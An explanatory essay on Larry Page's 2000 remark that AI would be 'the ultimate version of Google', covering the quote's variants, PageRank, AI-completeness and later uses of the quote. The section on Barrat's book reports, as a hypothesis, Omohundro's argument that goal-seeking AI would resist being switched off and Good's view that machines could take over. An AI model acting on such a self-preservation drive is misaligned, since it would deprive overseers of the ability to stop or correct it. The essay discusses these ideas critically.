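# Larry Page's statement that artificial intelligence "would be the ultimate version of Google"

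## What did Larry Page say in 2000, and has he been quoted correctly?

In October 2000 Larry Page, the co-founder of the search company Google, told an interviewer that "artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google". He was 27 and chief executive of the two-year-old company. He and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, were speaking to the American Academy of Achievement, an educational nonprofit that brings students together with prominent people at its summits. That year's summit was in London. According to the Academy's biographical page *Larry Page*, which also carries the interview, both men attended as student delegates because they still held places in Stanford University's doctoral program.

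### Search, and Google, in 2000

In 2000, a search engine gathered pages from the Web, indexed the words on them, and answered a query with a list of pages that contained the words in the query. The user then opened the pages to look for the answer. The hard part was ordering the list. Other engines ranked pages by how often the search word appeared, and Page complained in the interview that a search for "Stanford" brought up random pages that mentioned Stanford.

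His remedy came out of a project he began in late 1995, with no search engine in mind, to record which web pages linked to which. A link appears on the page it leads away from, so he reversed the list to see which pages linked to any given page. Some 10,000 pages linked to Stanford's home page, and there was room to show ten, so he needed a way to rank them. His ranking method became PageRank, which orders pages by the number and standing of the pages that link to them.

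"Standing" makes that definition circular, and the arithmetic copes by repetition. Broder (2015), in *Sergey and Larry awarded the Seoul Test-of-Time Award from WWW 2015*, credits a 1998 paper by Brin and Page with introducing Google to the world. In that paper they gave the score of a page A as

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

Here T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links leaving page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. Leaving d aside, a page with four outgoing links passes 2 to each linked page if its score is 8, and 0.25 to each if its score is 1. The computer starts from a guess and recalculates every score until the scores stop changing much. Page tried the method on universities, and it ranked them in the order he expected.

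This procedure doesn't require a computer to understand a page. That autumn, Brin acknowledged to a freelance writer that PageRank measured the value of a page, but not necessarily whether it delivered what the user was looking for (McGarvey, 2000, *Search Us, Says Google*). Google also looked at what other sites wrote about a page, which could also go wrong. A search for what was more evil than Satan had led to Microsoft's home page because so many sites called Microsoft evil, though Google fixed that error. This was the technology Page had when he talked about a search engine that understands.

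McGarvey's interview, which *Technology Review* published on November 1, 2000, also shows the company's size. Google ran more than 6,000 computers and had over a billion pages in its index. It answered 40 million queries a day through its own site and about 80 client sites, including Yahoo, which had made Google its default search tool in June. A six-person research group worked on projects that were a year away and might not succeed.

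The revenue is less certain. Page calculated that 15 million queries a day, at the industry's usual one cent each, would bring in about $14 million a quarter, but added that he was not saying Google made that much. That is at most $56 million a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search*, reports that Page claimed $80 million a year from search advertising in 2000, which is hard to reconcile with his calculation.

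Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, and in 2000 people applied the term to very modest programs. In the same interview, Brin recalled the "little programs for artificial intelligence" that he and a school friend had written, one of which would talk back to the user. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. That term became common only later, and Page did not use it, so any reading of his answer as being about AGI has to rest on his description of the search engine.

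### The whole answer

The interviewer asked Page where he would go next and what he saw himself doing in ten or twenty years. In the fullest written version, he begins, "I think Google is great because, basically", and then gives the famous sentence as the reason.

He then describes what he calls the ultimate search engine. It would grasp everything on the Web, "understand exactly what you wanted", and return "the right thing". He says this is "obviously artificial intelligence", since it could answer any question "because almost everything is on the Web, right?"

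That last step contains two claims. The first is that answering any question takes intelligence, which Page treats as obvious. The second is that the Web already holds the material for the answers, which was a generous view of the Web in 2000 and an even more generous view of what Google could search. Page said in the same interview that the Web had about two billion nodes, meaning pages, and Brin put Google's index at just over a billion. Google's announcement in June had counted 560 million pages indexed in full text and 500 million more only in part. Even by these figures, Google held the full text of well under half of the Web that the ultimate search engine would have to understand.

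Page added that Google was "nowhere near doing that now", but said it could get "incrementally closer", and that this was "basically what we work on". He called the work tremendously interesting intellectually.

In the recording, Page goes on to describe the size of Google's index and its roughly 6,000 computers, the same number McGarvey printed. The older transcript has yet another ending, in which Page returns to the question of what he would do with his life and talks about his other interests, including transport, sustainable energy, and inventions he made for fun but had no time to pursue.

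A later exchange in the interview affects how much can be read into "what we work on." When asked why he would ever go back to finish his degree, Page said he wanted to work on "very speculative" things and that Stanford was a great place for them. He said a company probably isn't the right place to do something if you are not sure it will work at all. He did not say which projects he meant, and AI may not have been among them, but the remark suggests that the work he had in mind for Google was incremental.

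Page described the search engine this way more than once. McGarvey gives nearly the same wording, "a smart tool that understands exactly what you want", and includes the same two further points, that it understands all the information on the Web and that it returns exactly the right thing. Page did not mention AI in that version. He kept using the description, and told Fortune (2012) that he had been saying the same thing about search for about ten years.

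### Three versions of the wording

Page's answer survives in three forms. The oldest written version is a transcript that the Academy of Achievement once had on its website, part of which a reader copied into a private page of interview notes, *Larry & Sergey (Google)*. The second is the shorter text on the Academy's site today. The Academy prints the same words on its page about Brin, so the shortening is not a mistake on a single page. The third is the recording, which has circulated widely in short clips since 2025.

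| Part of the answer | Older transcript | Academy's site now | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | "I think Google is great because, basically" | none | none in the circulating clips |
| The famous sentence | the same | the same | the same |
| The search engine | "So we have the ultimate search engine" | "So we have the ultimate search engine" | "if we had the ultimate search engine" |
| The label | "to be able to answer any question" | "to be able to answer any question" | "being able to answer any question" |
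| The disclaimer | "We're nowhere near doing that now" | "We're nowhere near doing that now" | the same, though some clips stop before it |

The nine words of the famous sentence appear in the same order in all three versions, so anyone who quotes only that sentence has quoted Page correctly.

Leaving out the lead-in changes the tone of the sentence more than its content. Page, then a young man, was giving a reason for liking his job, but the shortened quotation sounds like a definition of the company or a plan for it, and people have tended to use it that way since.

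The difference between "So we have" and "if we had" matters more. In print, "So we have the ultimate search engine" can be read as a claim that Google already had one, and a reader who stops there will miss Page's denial a few sentences later. "If we had" prevents that misreading and fits the description that follows, where every verb uses "would". Quiroz-Gutierrez and the transcript of a reposted clip both have "if we had", which is very probably what Page said.

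The Academy's editors certainly tidied his speech elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Page as saying that you type "Stanford" and get "sort of random pages", but the Academy's text puts the verbs in the past tense and drops "sort of". In the Academy's headline quotation, Page says he did not start out to "build" a search engine, but in the interview below it the verb is "do". These changes are harmless, but they are a reason to prefer the recording where the versions disagree. The remaining difference, "to be able" or "being able", doesn't affect the meaning.

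### Wrong dates, wrong captions, missing words

The real errors are in the reposted clips. One of them, *In a 2000 interview, Google co-founder Larry Page described artificial intelligence as*, is dated May 23, 2006, despite the year in its title. The mistake matters because by 2006 Page had handed the post of chief executive to Eric Schmidt, and Google was a public company with annual revenues of more than $10 billion. The same words would then have been much closer to a statement of corporate strategy. A second clip is dated January 1, 2000, about nine months too early. That cannot be the upload date, since YouTube did not exist yet, and it is probably a placeholder used when only the year was known.

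The second clip has a worse problem in its title, *Larry Page in 2000 on how Ai will replace google*. Another video is captioned with the claim that Page "predicted AI would beat Google". Page described AI as the last and best version of Google, and his answer doesn't mention a rival or anything replacing the company. Both captions impose the competition between Google and the chatbots of the 2020s on a conversation from 2000.

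The transcript under the "replace" caption runs two of Page's sentences together as "The right thing is obviously artificial intelligence". In his full answer, AI is the search engine and "the right thing" is what it gives the user, but the transcript makes AI the thing given.

The transcript of the 2006-dated clip stops just before Page's disclaimer that Google was "nowhere near" this ideal, and the one-sentence transcript omits it too. Without the disclaimer, Page seems to be announcing something Google was about to build rather than describing a distant ideal. Quiroz-Gutierrez keeps the phrase and puts it in his headline, which makes his article the safest of the recent versions to quote.

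Even the full answer is not quite a prediction, though the interview format makes it easy to read as one. Page said that Google could get closer to the ultimate search engine and that he found the work interesting. He never said that it would exist within ten or twenty years, which was the interviewer's timeframe, or by any other date.

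## What did Page mean by artificial intelligence, and did he keep saying it?

In 2000, Page argued that because almost everything is on the Web, a system that understood all of it and the user's request could answer any question, and that this would be artificial intelligence. He was describing the upper limit of a search engine, and he did not mention a machine that has its own aims or thinks the way people do.

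The idea predates the 2000 interview. Search Engine Land's *On Google’s 21st birthday, a look back in time* includes a conversation with Page from about a week after Netscape, the browser company, adopted Google's technology. The conversation took place before the Yahoo deal of June 2000, since the interviewer could only speculate that Google might sell its search to other sites. According to this early account, the best search "requires artificial intelligence" because the engine must understand both the question and everything on the Web.

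### A question that links can't answer

Vacation planning was one of Page's favorite examples. He told Helft (2012), in *Fortune Exclusive*, that a good system would combine what it knew about your preferences, the weather, and the prices of flights and hotels. A family might ask such a system, "Where can we go for a quiet, warm week in March for $3,000?"

To answer, the system has to understand the Web. The fares are on one page, the hotel rates on another, and the March temperatures on a third. A notice that the cheapest hotel is closed until April may be on a page that nobody links to. The system has to identify which numbers are prices, detect the closure, and add up the costs. PageRank does none of this, and a magazine article about beaches that many pages link to will outrank the hotel's notice.

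The system also has to understand the family. It needs to know how many people "we" includes and whether the $3,000 covers flights. It also needs to know what they mean by "quiet", since parents of a toddler mean something different from a couple who want to be away from small children. The pattern of links between pages contains no information about the person asking.

Then it has to return the right thing, which for the family is a plan with dates and prices, or perhaps a question back to them. Link ranking returns a list, and the family still has to do the planning. Google had a button, "I'm Feeling Lucky", that skipped the list. In a 2014 conversation transcribed by the investment firm Khosla Ventures, Page said the button was supposed to take people directly to the answer, but "it didn't work that well". Even when it worked, it took them to an existing page, and what the family needs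 isn't on any page.

### Is search "AI-complete"?

Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it fully would require solving artificial intelligence as a whole. They modeled the term on "NP-complete", from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Every problem in a large class can be translated into an NP-complete problem, so a fast method for solving that one problem would give a fast method for solving them all. Theorists prove that a problem is NP-complete, whereas calling a problem AI-complete is an unproven judgment that it has no shortcut.

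Brin wrote in Google's *2008 Founders' Letter*, one of the yearly shareholder letters he and Page took turns writing, that "Perfect search requires human-level artificial intelligence". The other half of the claim is that a system capable of perfect search, and so able to answer any question, could also do any other intellectual task.

In *Google Founder*, a discussion started by James Bowery (2007), Matt Mahoney, who ran a text-compression benchmark, described a shortcut for judging whether a sentence makes sense. Instead of analyzing the sentence's grammar and meaning, a computer could count how often the same words occur together in a large body of text. With one gigabyte of text, he estimated, exact matches run out at about three words. With ten terabytes, ten thousand times as much, they run out at about five. He said this was not AI but got you closer, and asked why Google wouldn't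 use brute force if it could get away with it. Bowery replied that looking things up would never produce what Page called the perfect answer. Both points seem right. Matching can improve a search engine for years without any understanding, but the amount of text needed grows far too quickly for it to reach the limit Page described.

A more awkward problem is that Page's argument needed almost everything to be on the Web, but the more complete the Web is, the less intelligence the system needs. The system only has to find an answer that someone has already written down. For a question nobody has answered, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics, reading the whole Web isn't enough and the system must work the answer out. The argument is strongest for cases like the vacation, where the facts are on the Web but the answer isn't.

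Page later conceded part of this in Google's *2007 Founders' Letter*, where he wrote that a search sometimes fails because the information "simply isn't available on the web". To fix this, he wanted to get people to write more using Knol, a tool for publishing articles. He was treating the problem as missing content rather than missing reasoning.

The inference from being able to answer questions to being able to do tasks is fairly sound for intellectual work. For example, a full answer to "What program would do this job?" is the program itself. The inference fails for physical work, because describing how to fix a roof doesn't fix it. But AGI, as usually defined, covers only intellectual tasks, so a system that could answer literally any question would come close to it, while one that could answer only the questions people actually type into a search box might fall far short. Page said "any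 question", and the main uncertainty is how literally he meant it.

### Stanford, 2002

The best evidence that Page meant it literally is a talk he gave at Stanford on May 1, 2002, with Eric Schmidt, by then Google's chief executive. Stanford eCorner's *Google Mission* (2002) explains Google's mission to organize the world's information as meeting the familiar conditions of understanding everything in the world, understanding what the user wants, and giving the right thing, and it acknowledges that Google did "not quite do this yet".

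Someone then asked whether Google would always be a search engine. In the official transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), the speaker replies that the mission will take a while "since I had it complete", which means "that's our official intelligence". Neither phrase makes sense as printed. "Official intelligence" is almost certainly "artificial intelligence". "I had it complete" is probably "it's AI-complete", a conjecture based on the similar sound and on the speaker then wondering whether the audience knows what the expression means.

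The reply continues that search means "you can answer any question", and therefore "you can do basically anything". If Page said this, he was claiming both halves of AI-completeness. There is some doubt about who was speaking, because the transcript has no speaker labels and Stanford's library catalogs the recording under both names, as Schmidt and Page (2002), *Envisioning the Future for Google*. The remark about completeness comes from the person who had "laid out" the mission, and eCorner credits the explanation of the mission to Page. But an interruption follows ("Can we just answer the question 'never'?") that could well be Schmidt's. The line about doing anything comes after it and sounds like Page resuming his point, though it may not be.

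Brin described the same idea in grander terms that summer. When *Red Herring* asked him what a perfect search engine would look like, he said it "would be the mind of God", as Willison (2002) quotes him in *The mind of God*. He then gave Page's version, an engine that knows exactly what you want and gives you back exactly what you need. People sometimes conflate the two descriptions, but the comparison to the mind of God was Brin's.

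### From the 2005 letter to the 2007 lecture

Page put the argument in writing in Google's *2005 Founders' Letter*. He wrote that to understand queries and all the world's information, "we will have to make Google smart, and that requires artificial intelligence". He said Google believed in large-scale AI, with a lot of computation and data, and wanted to build the best center in the world for such work. The letter is more reliable than any of the reported conversations because he chose the words himself and addressed them to shareholders.

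Page spoke at Google's Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2006, but the surviving accounts are secondhand. John Battelle's *When You're Worth More Than Ten Billion…* quotes a Channel 4 television report in which Page says that the ultimate search engine would understand everything in the world, and that "in computer science we call that Artificial Intelligence". *Inside the Google mind*, a post on the writer Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, relays a more hesitant version from another blog: "some people could call that artificial intelligence". Page also reportedly said that search was only about 5 percent finished and that many of Google's systems already used learning techniques.

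According to the summary on Carr's blog, Page refused to predict when Google would have an AI, but Ben Goertzel (2007), in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, reports him saying in the same talk that an AI could be a reality in just a few years. Goertzel ran a small company trying to build AGI, and he was working from the same blog. Page may have said both, but Goertzel's account is weak evidence that he made a forecast.

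The February 2007 lecture is better documented, because the news site CNET posted a video clip and Bowery transcribed it. Page was addressing the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Modha (2007), in *Google and AI*, dates the lecture to the Friday night, February 16. Page predicted that AI would be "a lot of computation" more than clever algorithms worked out on a whiteboard. He said that some people at Google "are really trying to build artificial intelligence" on a large scale. He then repeated his earlier argument that a perfect answer to any query would be AI, and added that it was not as far off as people think.

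Page's remark that people at Google were trying to build AI went further than anything in the 2000 interview, where he had treated AI as a distant ideal that Google could approach. He did not say how many people were working on it or what they were building.

### The DNA argument

Page supported his prediction by comparing human DNA to software. He said that DNA is about 600 megabytes when compressed, which is smaller than Windows or Linux, and that this includes whatever it takes to start up a brain. He concluded that the brain's algorithms probably aren't very complicated and that human intelligence comes mostly from the amount of computation.

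The number is reasonable. Human DNA has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters. There are four possible letters, so each pair takes two bits to record. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which compression could reduce to about 600. In the 2007 blog post *Larry Page talks about AI*, a supporter guessed that only a tenth of the DNA concerns the brain, which would leave 60 megabytes.

The inference from the number drew more criticism. In the comments under Battelle's *Larry Page on AI*, one reader thought Page had confused the data stored in DNA with the memory and processing power of a brain. The reader also objected that DNA alone doesn't build a person, because development depends on many other cues, and that DNA is not the program that runs the mind. Another complaint was that Page hadn't said what he meant by AI, so Google could announce success without disclosing how it had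 measured it. Page's defenders in the thread said that he was speaking figuratively and that his number was, if anything, too high, since much of our DNA seems to carry no information.

Bowery made a more useful remark while arguing with Mahoney about compression and learning, though he wasn't replying to Page's DNA figure. A child, he wrote, uses its genes to learn a language from the speech around it. Language then gives the child access to a culture, which is knowledge that generations of people worked out and passed on in words. If that is right, an adult mind depends on far more information than its DNA contains. Even if the 600 megabytes limit the size of the learning program, they don't limit what it has to learn.

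Later developments support Page's main prediction. Today's language models were trained on enormous amounts of text with enormous amounts of computation, and the training code is short compared with an operating system. This also counts against Goertzel's argument that AGI was a deep conceptual problem that great coding plus lots of data would not solve.

But it also fits Bowery's remark about culture. A large trained model's abilities are stored in learned settings that take up many times 600 megabytes and come mostly from things people wrote. Page's 2005 letter, which mentioned both computation and data, was closer to how things turned out than the DNA argument, which leaves out the data.

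A short program can still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. Brin wrote in Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter* that neural networks, the technique behind the later successes, were "a forgotten footnote in computer science" when he and Page started Google. Researchers had to revive and improve the technique, and some of the improvements were clever algorithms of the kind Page expected to matter less. His remark about timing, "not that far off," can't be judged right or wrong because it gives no date.

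### A million miles away

After 2007 the founders sounded more cautious. In the Google letter for 2008, which Page also signed, Brin wrote that many at the company believed human-level AI was "still quite distant". In Google's *2009 Founders' Letter*, Page called the perfect search engine "our ultimate goal", said it was still a long way off, and didn't mention AI. He also didn't mention AI when he described the perfect search engine to Helft in 2012.

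Page was still describing this goal in 2014. The Next Web's *Google is still ‘a million miles away’ from being the search engine* (2014) reported Google's *2013 Founders' Letter* as new on May 15, 2014, despite the year in the letter's title. Page wrote that Google was in many ways "a million miles away" from the search engine of his dreams, partly because it is hard to understand information deeply. He gave a small example of progress, in which a user could ask how tall the Eiffel Tower is and then ask when "it" was built, and Google would correctly interpret "it".

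In the Khosla conversation, released that July, Page again described search as trying to understand everything in the world. When Vinod Khosla asked both founders about machine learning and AI, Brin answered. He hoped that DeepMind, the London AI company Google had just bought, would one day produce a "fully reasoning AI", but thought it would be foolish to predict when. Page thus kept describing the ultimate search engine in the same way, but was much less consistent about calling it artificial intelligence.

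### Was search the means or the end?

Page may have seen search as a way to build AI, if one recollection is accurate. In *Wired* in October 2014, the technology writer Kevin Kelly recalled telling Page at a small Google party around 2002 that he didn't see the point of free web search when there were so many search companies. Page replied, "Oh, we're really making an AI." Kelly concluded, in a passage that Afflictor's *Oh, We're Really Making An AI* reprints, that "Google is using search to make its AI better", rather than using AI to make its search better. He pointed to the 14 AI and robotics companies that Google had bought in the preceding years.

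Kelly is the only witness, and he published the story about twelve years after the party. It is still believable because it fits the Stanford talk from the same year as the party, but what Page meant is unclear. Kelly took the "really" in "we're really making an AI" to mean that search was a stage on the way to something else. If Page thought that perfect search was AI-complete, though, the remark could be a short version of his usual argument, and he may only have meant that search was a much bigger problem than Kelly supposed.

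On Page's argument, the finished search engine and the finished AI are the same thing, so wanting AI for search and wanting it for its own sake eventually lead to the same result. Until then, the difference matters a great deal to what a company funds. A company that wants AI only for search has little reason to fund a program that learns to play video games and does nothing for search, while a company that wants AI for its own sake has good reason to.

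Search could serve AI in the way Kelly suggested. Queries and clicks are a huge record of what people meant by their words, and in the 2008 Google letter Brin credited large data sets and computing clusters for the company's progress in translation and speech recognition. This shows that search was useful for building AI, but not that Google built search for that purpose.

Page himself nearly always described AI as a way to improve search. In the 2005 letter, he said Google needed AI to understand queries. By March 2014, Google had just bought DeepMind, a company that aimed to build general intelligence. When the interviewer Charlie Rose asked him at a TED conference that month where DeepMind fitted in, Page introduced it as a continuation of search, and talked about trying to understand everything and make computers less clunky.

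Goertzel also told a story that is hard to reconcile with Kelly's reading. When Goertzel spoke at Google in May 2007, Peter Norvig, the company's director of research, introduced him with a joke. Norvig said Page had asked him whether Google shouldn't be doing something about "this Strong AI stuff", meaning AI with a mind like a person's. He said he had therefore entered human-level intelligence in the planning spreadsheet for 2030, and within an hour a colleague had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later. Goertzel was paraphrasing from memory, and Norvig was trying to get a laugh. But if Page did ask something like that, the question is strange, because on Kelly's reading Google had "really" been making an AI since 2002.

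## Who has quoted the sentence, and what did they use it to show?

The claim that Google aimed at human-level AI from its early years matters most to people who think such an AI would be dangerous. One of them is James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker whose book *Our Final Invention* came out in October 2013. In a line reproduced in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, he says he wrote the book to warn that AI "could drive mankind into extinction", which he thought likely unless people began preparing carefully.

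### Barrat and the race to AGI

Barrat's argument starts with I. J. Good, a statistician who worked on German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book, sets out Good's reasoning from 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. By 1998 he had changed his mind, and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

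This could go badly even if the machine isn't malicious. Barrat relies on Steve Omohundro, who argued that a system pursuing a goal will tend to gather resources and protect itself, because it can't reach the goal if someone turns it off. On this view, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions.

Google appears as one of the competitors. According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), a detailed review of the book, whoever builds AGI first could use it against everyone else, so companies and governments will hurry even if they worry about losing control. The reviewer asks whether anybody doubts that Google would gain an overwhelming advantage from an AGI-level understanding of what it collects from the Web. This point may be the reviewer's own rather than Barrat's, but Scoblete's review, also titled *Our Final Invention*, names Google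 among those racing to perfect AI too. The publisher's description, Macmillan's *Our Final Invention*, puts spending on human-level AI in the billions but names no company.

Neither the excerpt nor Fourmilab's review quotes Page, but the advantage the reviewer describes is almost exactly Page's ultimate search engine, and his sentence could be used to support this argument. Page said that AI would be the final form of Google, and an AI that could answer any question would be close to AGI, so one might conclude that Google has been trying to build AGI since 2000.

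The sentence supports part of this. It shows that Page saw very early how much a search company stood to gain from AI, which is a motive for building it, but it doesn't show that Google had a project to do so. Brin gives a better statement of the company's purpose in the same interview, when he is asked at the start what he hoped to accomplish with Google. In the Academy of Achievement text, he answers that the mission is to make the world's information accessible and useful, and that he hopes to provide instant access to any information anybody ever wants. He doesn't mention AI, which came up only later, when the interviewer asked Page about his own future.

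Page called getting closer to the ultimate search engine "basically what we work on", which gives the ambition claim some support. But people often work toward an ideal without planning to reach it, as doctors do when they try to keep patients healthy without planning to abolish death.

People had also talked about human-level AI long before 2000 without building it. Fourmilab's reviewer, who began programming in the 1960s, recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Given that history, a computer scientist's hopeful remark about AI in 2000 is weak evidence that anyone was about to build it.

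Even if Google did have the ambition, that would not show that the result would be dangerous. Page described a search engine that answers questions, whereas Omohundro's argument is about systems that pursue goals. Nothing in Page's description suggests that the search engine would resist being turned off. But a machine that could answer any question could explain how to build a smarter version of itself, which is the ability Good's argument depends on. Someone would still have to build what it designed.

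In *Our Final Invention*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2014) thought that Barrat wasn't curious enough about why many people who claim to be AI experts disagree with him, and that critics had often given an argument some thought before rejecting it. Quoting Page wouldn't answer this criticism, since Page's answer doesn't address whether people could control such a machine.

### Carr and Google's idea of the mind

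The writer Nicholas Carr also believed that Google wanted to build AI, but he worried about what this implied about human thinking. In *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Carr (2008) says that Page and Brin often spoke of turning their search engine into an AI like HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He quotes similar statements rather than the sentence from 2000, and some of them are better evidence that Google wanted to build AI.

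The most important quotation comes from a speech by Page that Carr dates only to "a few years back". Page said that the ultimate search engine would be as smart as people or smarter, and that "For us, working on search is a way to work on artificial intelligence." In the 2000 interview, he described AI as what search would become if it were perfect, but here he describes search as a means to AI, which is also how Kevin Kelly understood Page's remark at the party. This line is therefore better evidence than the famous one that Google was after AI for its own sake, though it would be best to find out when and where Page said it before quoting it.

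Carr also quotes Page's 2007 remark about trying to build AI on a large scale, and Brin's statement in a 2004 *Newsweek* interview that you would be better off with all the world's information attached directly to your brain, or with an artificial brain smarter than your own.

Carr bases his criticism on the example of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch in the late 19th century. Taylor broke each job into small steps, tested different ways of doing each step, and had the workers follow the best one. Productivity rose, but the workers complained that he had turned them into automatons. Carr argues that Google is doing the same to mental work. The company runs thousands of experiments a day to refine its algorithms, and it treats information as something to extract as efficiently as possible. Carr infers from the founders' talk of improving on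 the brain that they believe intelligence is a mechanical process that can be measured and optimized, a view that leaves little room for contemplation or ambiguity.

The sentence from 2000 can't support that inference. Page said that a machine that answers any question would be artificially intelligent, which is a claim about the machine, just as an engineer can build an aircraft without believing that birds have engines. He also didn't propose there attaching anything to anyone's brain.

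Carr's case is stronger when it rests on what Page said later. In his 2007 argument about DNA, Page did treat the brain as a computer. But that view of how brains work doesn't imply that he thought contemplation was a waste of time.

Carr had made a subtler objection in his 2006 post on Rough Type, in response to Page's talk of a search engine that would understand everything in the world. He asked whether people who relied on such tools would come to accept a kind of understanding that is separate from the individual thinker. The same question applies to the 2000 interview, where the search engine does the understanding and the user gets the right thing. If you ask whether two medicines are safe to take together and get a correct "no", you are better off, but you don't know why they are dangerous or what would happen with a third medicine. One could reply that people have always depended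 on what doctors and librarians understand, and that an answer can come with an explanation, though this assumes that people will read the explanation.

In Xconomy's January 2008 interview *IT Matters*, Carr said that Google didn't talk about AI frivolously and added, "I take them at their word." He also said that the company had found a way to make a huge amount of money and was buying a lot of computers. He didn't think anyone was building a replica of human intelligence, but he expected systems that could think and make decisions "in some rudimentary way".

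Nicholas Carr ended his book *The Big Switch* with an anecdote that people often tell alongside Page's remarks. *We are scanning them to be read by an AI* recounts that the historian George Dyson visited Google in October 2005 and asked an engineer about its plan to scan the world's libraries. The engineer told him that the books were for an AI to read, not people. This remark comes from one unnamed engineer, and it also fits the interpretation that Page was talking about ordinary search, because most library books weren't on the Web and a search engine meant to answer any question would have to read them.

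### The clip comes back as a prophecy

When the recording spread in 2025, most people who shared it thought Page had foreseen the AI products they were using, and they weren't worried about Google's intentions. The clip titled *Larry Page in 2000 on how Ai will replace google* carries hashtags for ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's AI model. But a short profile of Page on the same web page correctly presents the sentence as a description of "an ideal search engine".

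Of the writers who revived the quote, Quiroz-Gutierrez made the most careful claim. In December 2025 he wrote that Page's vision sounded "eerily close" to what Gemini was making possible, and that Gemini might be the closest Google had come to realizing it, but he didn't say that Google had done so.

Page predicted less in the undated sentence than the clips suggest. He said only that Google could get "incrementally closer", and it has. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) identifies two of the steps. BERT, a 2018 language model, helped Google's search take account of word order and small words such as prepositions. A search engine that only counts words would treat "flights from Lisbon to London" and "flights from London to Lisbon" as the same search. MUM, from 2021, was meant to improve understanding further by combining information from different formats.

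The next step was less steady than the progress Page had described. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's own account, OpenAI released ChatGPT first, in late 2022, and Google scrambled for months before it released its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, in February 2023. If Page's sentence was a forecast about Google in particular, a competitor partly fulfilled it.

There is also a selection effect, because people tend to quote old remarks that match the present. They don't quote Page's hope in the 2007 letter that people would fill the gaps in the Web by writing articles on Knol, which Google later shut down. One remark that turned out well can't establish his foresight, because a fair test would also count the misses.

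### Has Google built the ultimate search engine?

Page's description sets three conditions that can be used to test AI Mode, a tab that Google added to its search engine in May 2025. AI Mode answers a question in ordinary language instead of presenting a list of links. In December 2025, Google began running it on a version of Gemini 3.

The ultimate search engine would understand everything on the Web. A language model learns general patterns and many facts from the text it was trained on, and it can read further pages when a question comes in. Quiroz-Gutierrez points to Gemini's context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, which was 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 750,000 words. That would fill 1,500 web pages of 500 words each, a tiny part of the Web, so something still has to choose which pages the model reads.

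Google has come a long way toward understanding any page it finds on the Web, but it may not find every page. For example, a language model helping the family plan its March vacation can understand a notice that the cheapest hotel is closed, but the search that supplies its pages may miss the notice if nobody links to it.

The second condition is that it would understand exactly what you wanted. Progress since 2000 is clearest here, because people can now ask a long question in their own words and add details as they go. Quiroz-Gutierrez concedes that Gemini may not yet be able to predict a user's needs, but Page's condition doesn't require prediction. A system could do this well by asking users to clarify their requests.

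Page's last condition is that it would give you the right thing. The *Fortune* article offers little evidence of this. It reports that Gemini 3 outpaced ChatGPT and Claude in benchmark tests and that Google expects better answers to complicated questions, but a higher ranking doesn't show how often AI Mode is right. The article gives no error rate for AI Mode, so the claim that Gemini "might be close" rests on what the product can do at its best.

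The error rate would have to be very low. Google handles more than 3.5 billion searches a day, according to the Academy's page. If AI answered all of them and was right 99 percent of the time, it would give more than 35 million wrong answers a day. A wrong answer is also harder for a user to spot than a bad list of links, because the list shows several sources to compare.

Gemini has gone beyond what Page described in one respect. It can manage an inbox and send emails for its user, while the search engine of 2000 only answered questions. The products of 2025 can do things Page left out and still miss the hotel's notice, so they aren't simply a partial version of his ideal.

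## Did Google in fact set out to build human-level AI?

The claim that Google aimed at human-level AI from its early years combines three claims, some of which could be true without the others. The first is that Page himself had this aim. The second is that he wanted general intelligence, not just a search engine that gave better answers. The third is that the aim affected how Google spent its money and whom it hired, because otherwise it was only something one of the founders hoped for.

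Each claim needs different evidence. If Page had the aim, we would expect him to have talked about it before AI was fashionable. He did, most clearly in the 2005 letter and, if Kevin Kelly remembers correctly, at a party around 2002. If he wanted general intelligence, Google would have paid for research that didn't help people search the Web. If the aim influenced what the company did, Google would have used AI in its main product early, and moved quickly when its researchers found a method that worked.

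### 2000 to 2010: a search engine tuned by hand

The best-known evidence from Google's first decade is the remark to George Dyson about scanning books for an AI to read. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2005) attributes it to "one of my hosts", who made it after Dyson gave a talk at the company. Nicholas Carr's blog post *Beyond Google and evil* calls the host an engineer. That is a reasonable guess, since engineers had invited Dyson, but Dyson doesn't give the host's name or job. The host may have known why Google was scanning books, or may just have been enjoying a conversation with a visitor who had come to talk about the origins of computing.

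The remark also suited Dyson's essay, in which he compares Google to a cathedral under construction and ends by wondering how anyone would recognize a true AI. He probably reported it accurately, but he describes the mood at Google as both playful and reverent, so the host could have been half joking.

The search engineers' work in those years is much better documented, and it suggests the opposite. Ranking is well suited to machine learning, in which a program works out a formula from examples instead of following one that people wrote. By 2008 Google was combining about 200 signals, or measurements of a page and its fit to the query, into a score. It had plenty of examples, because it recorded how people used the results and paid raters to judge them. A program could try different weights for the signals and keep the ones that put the best-rated pages on top.

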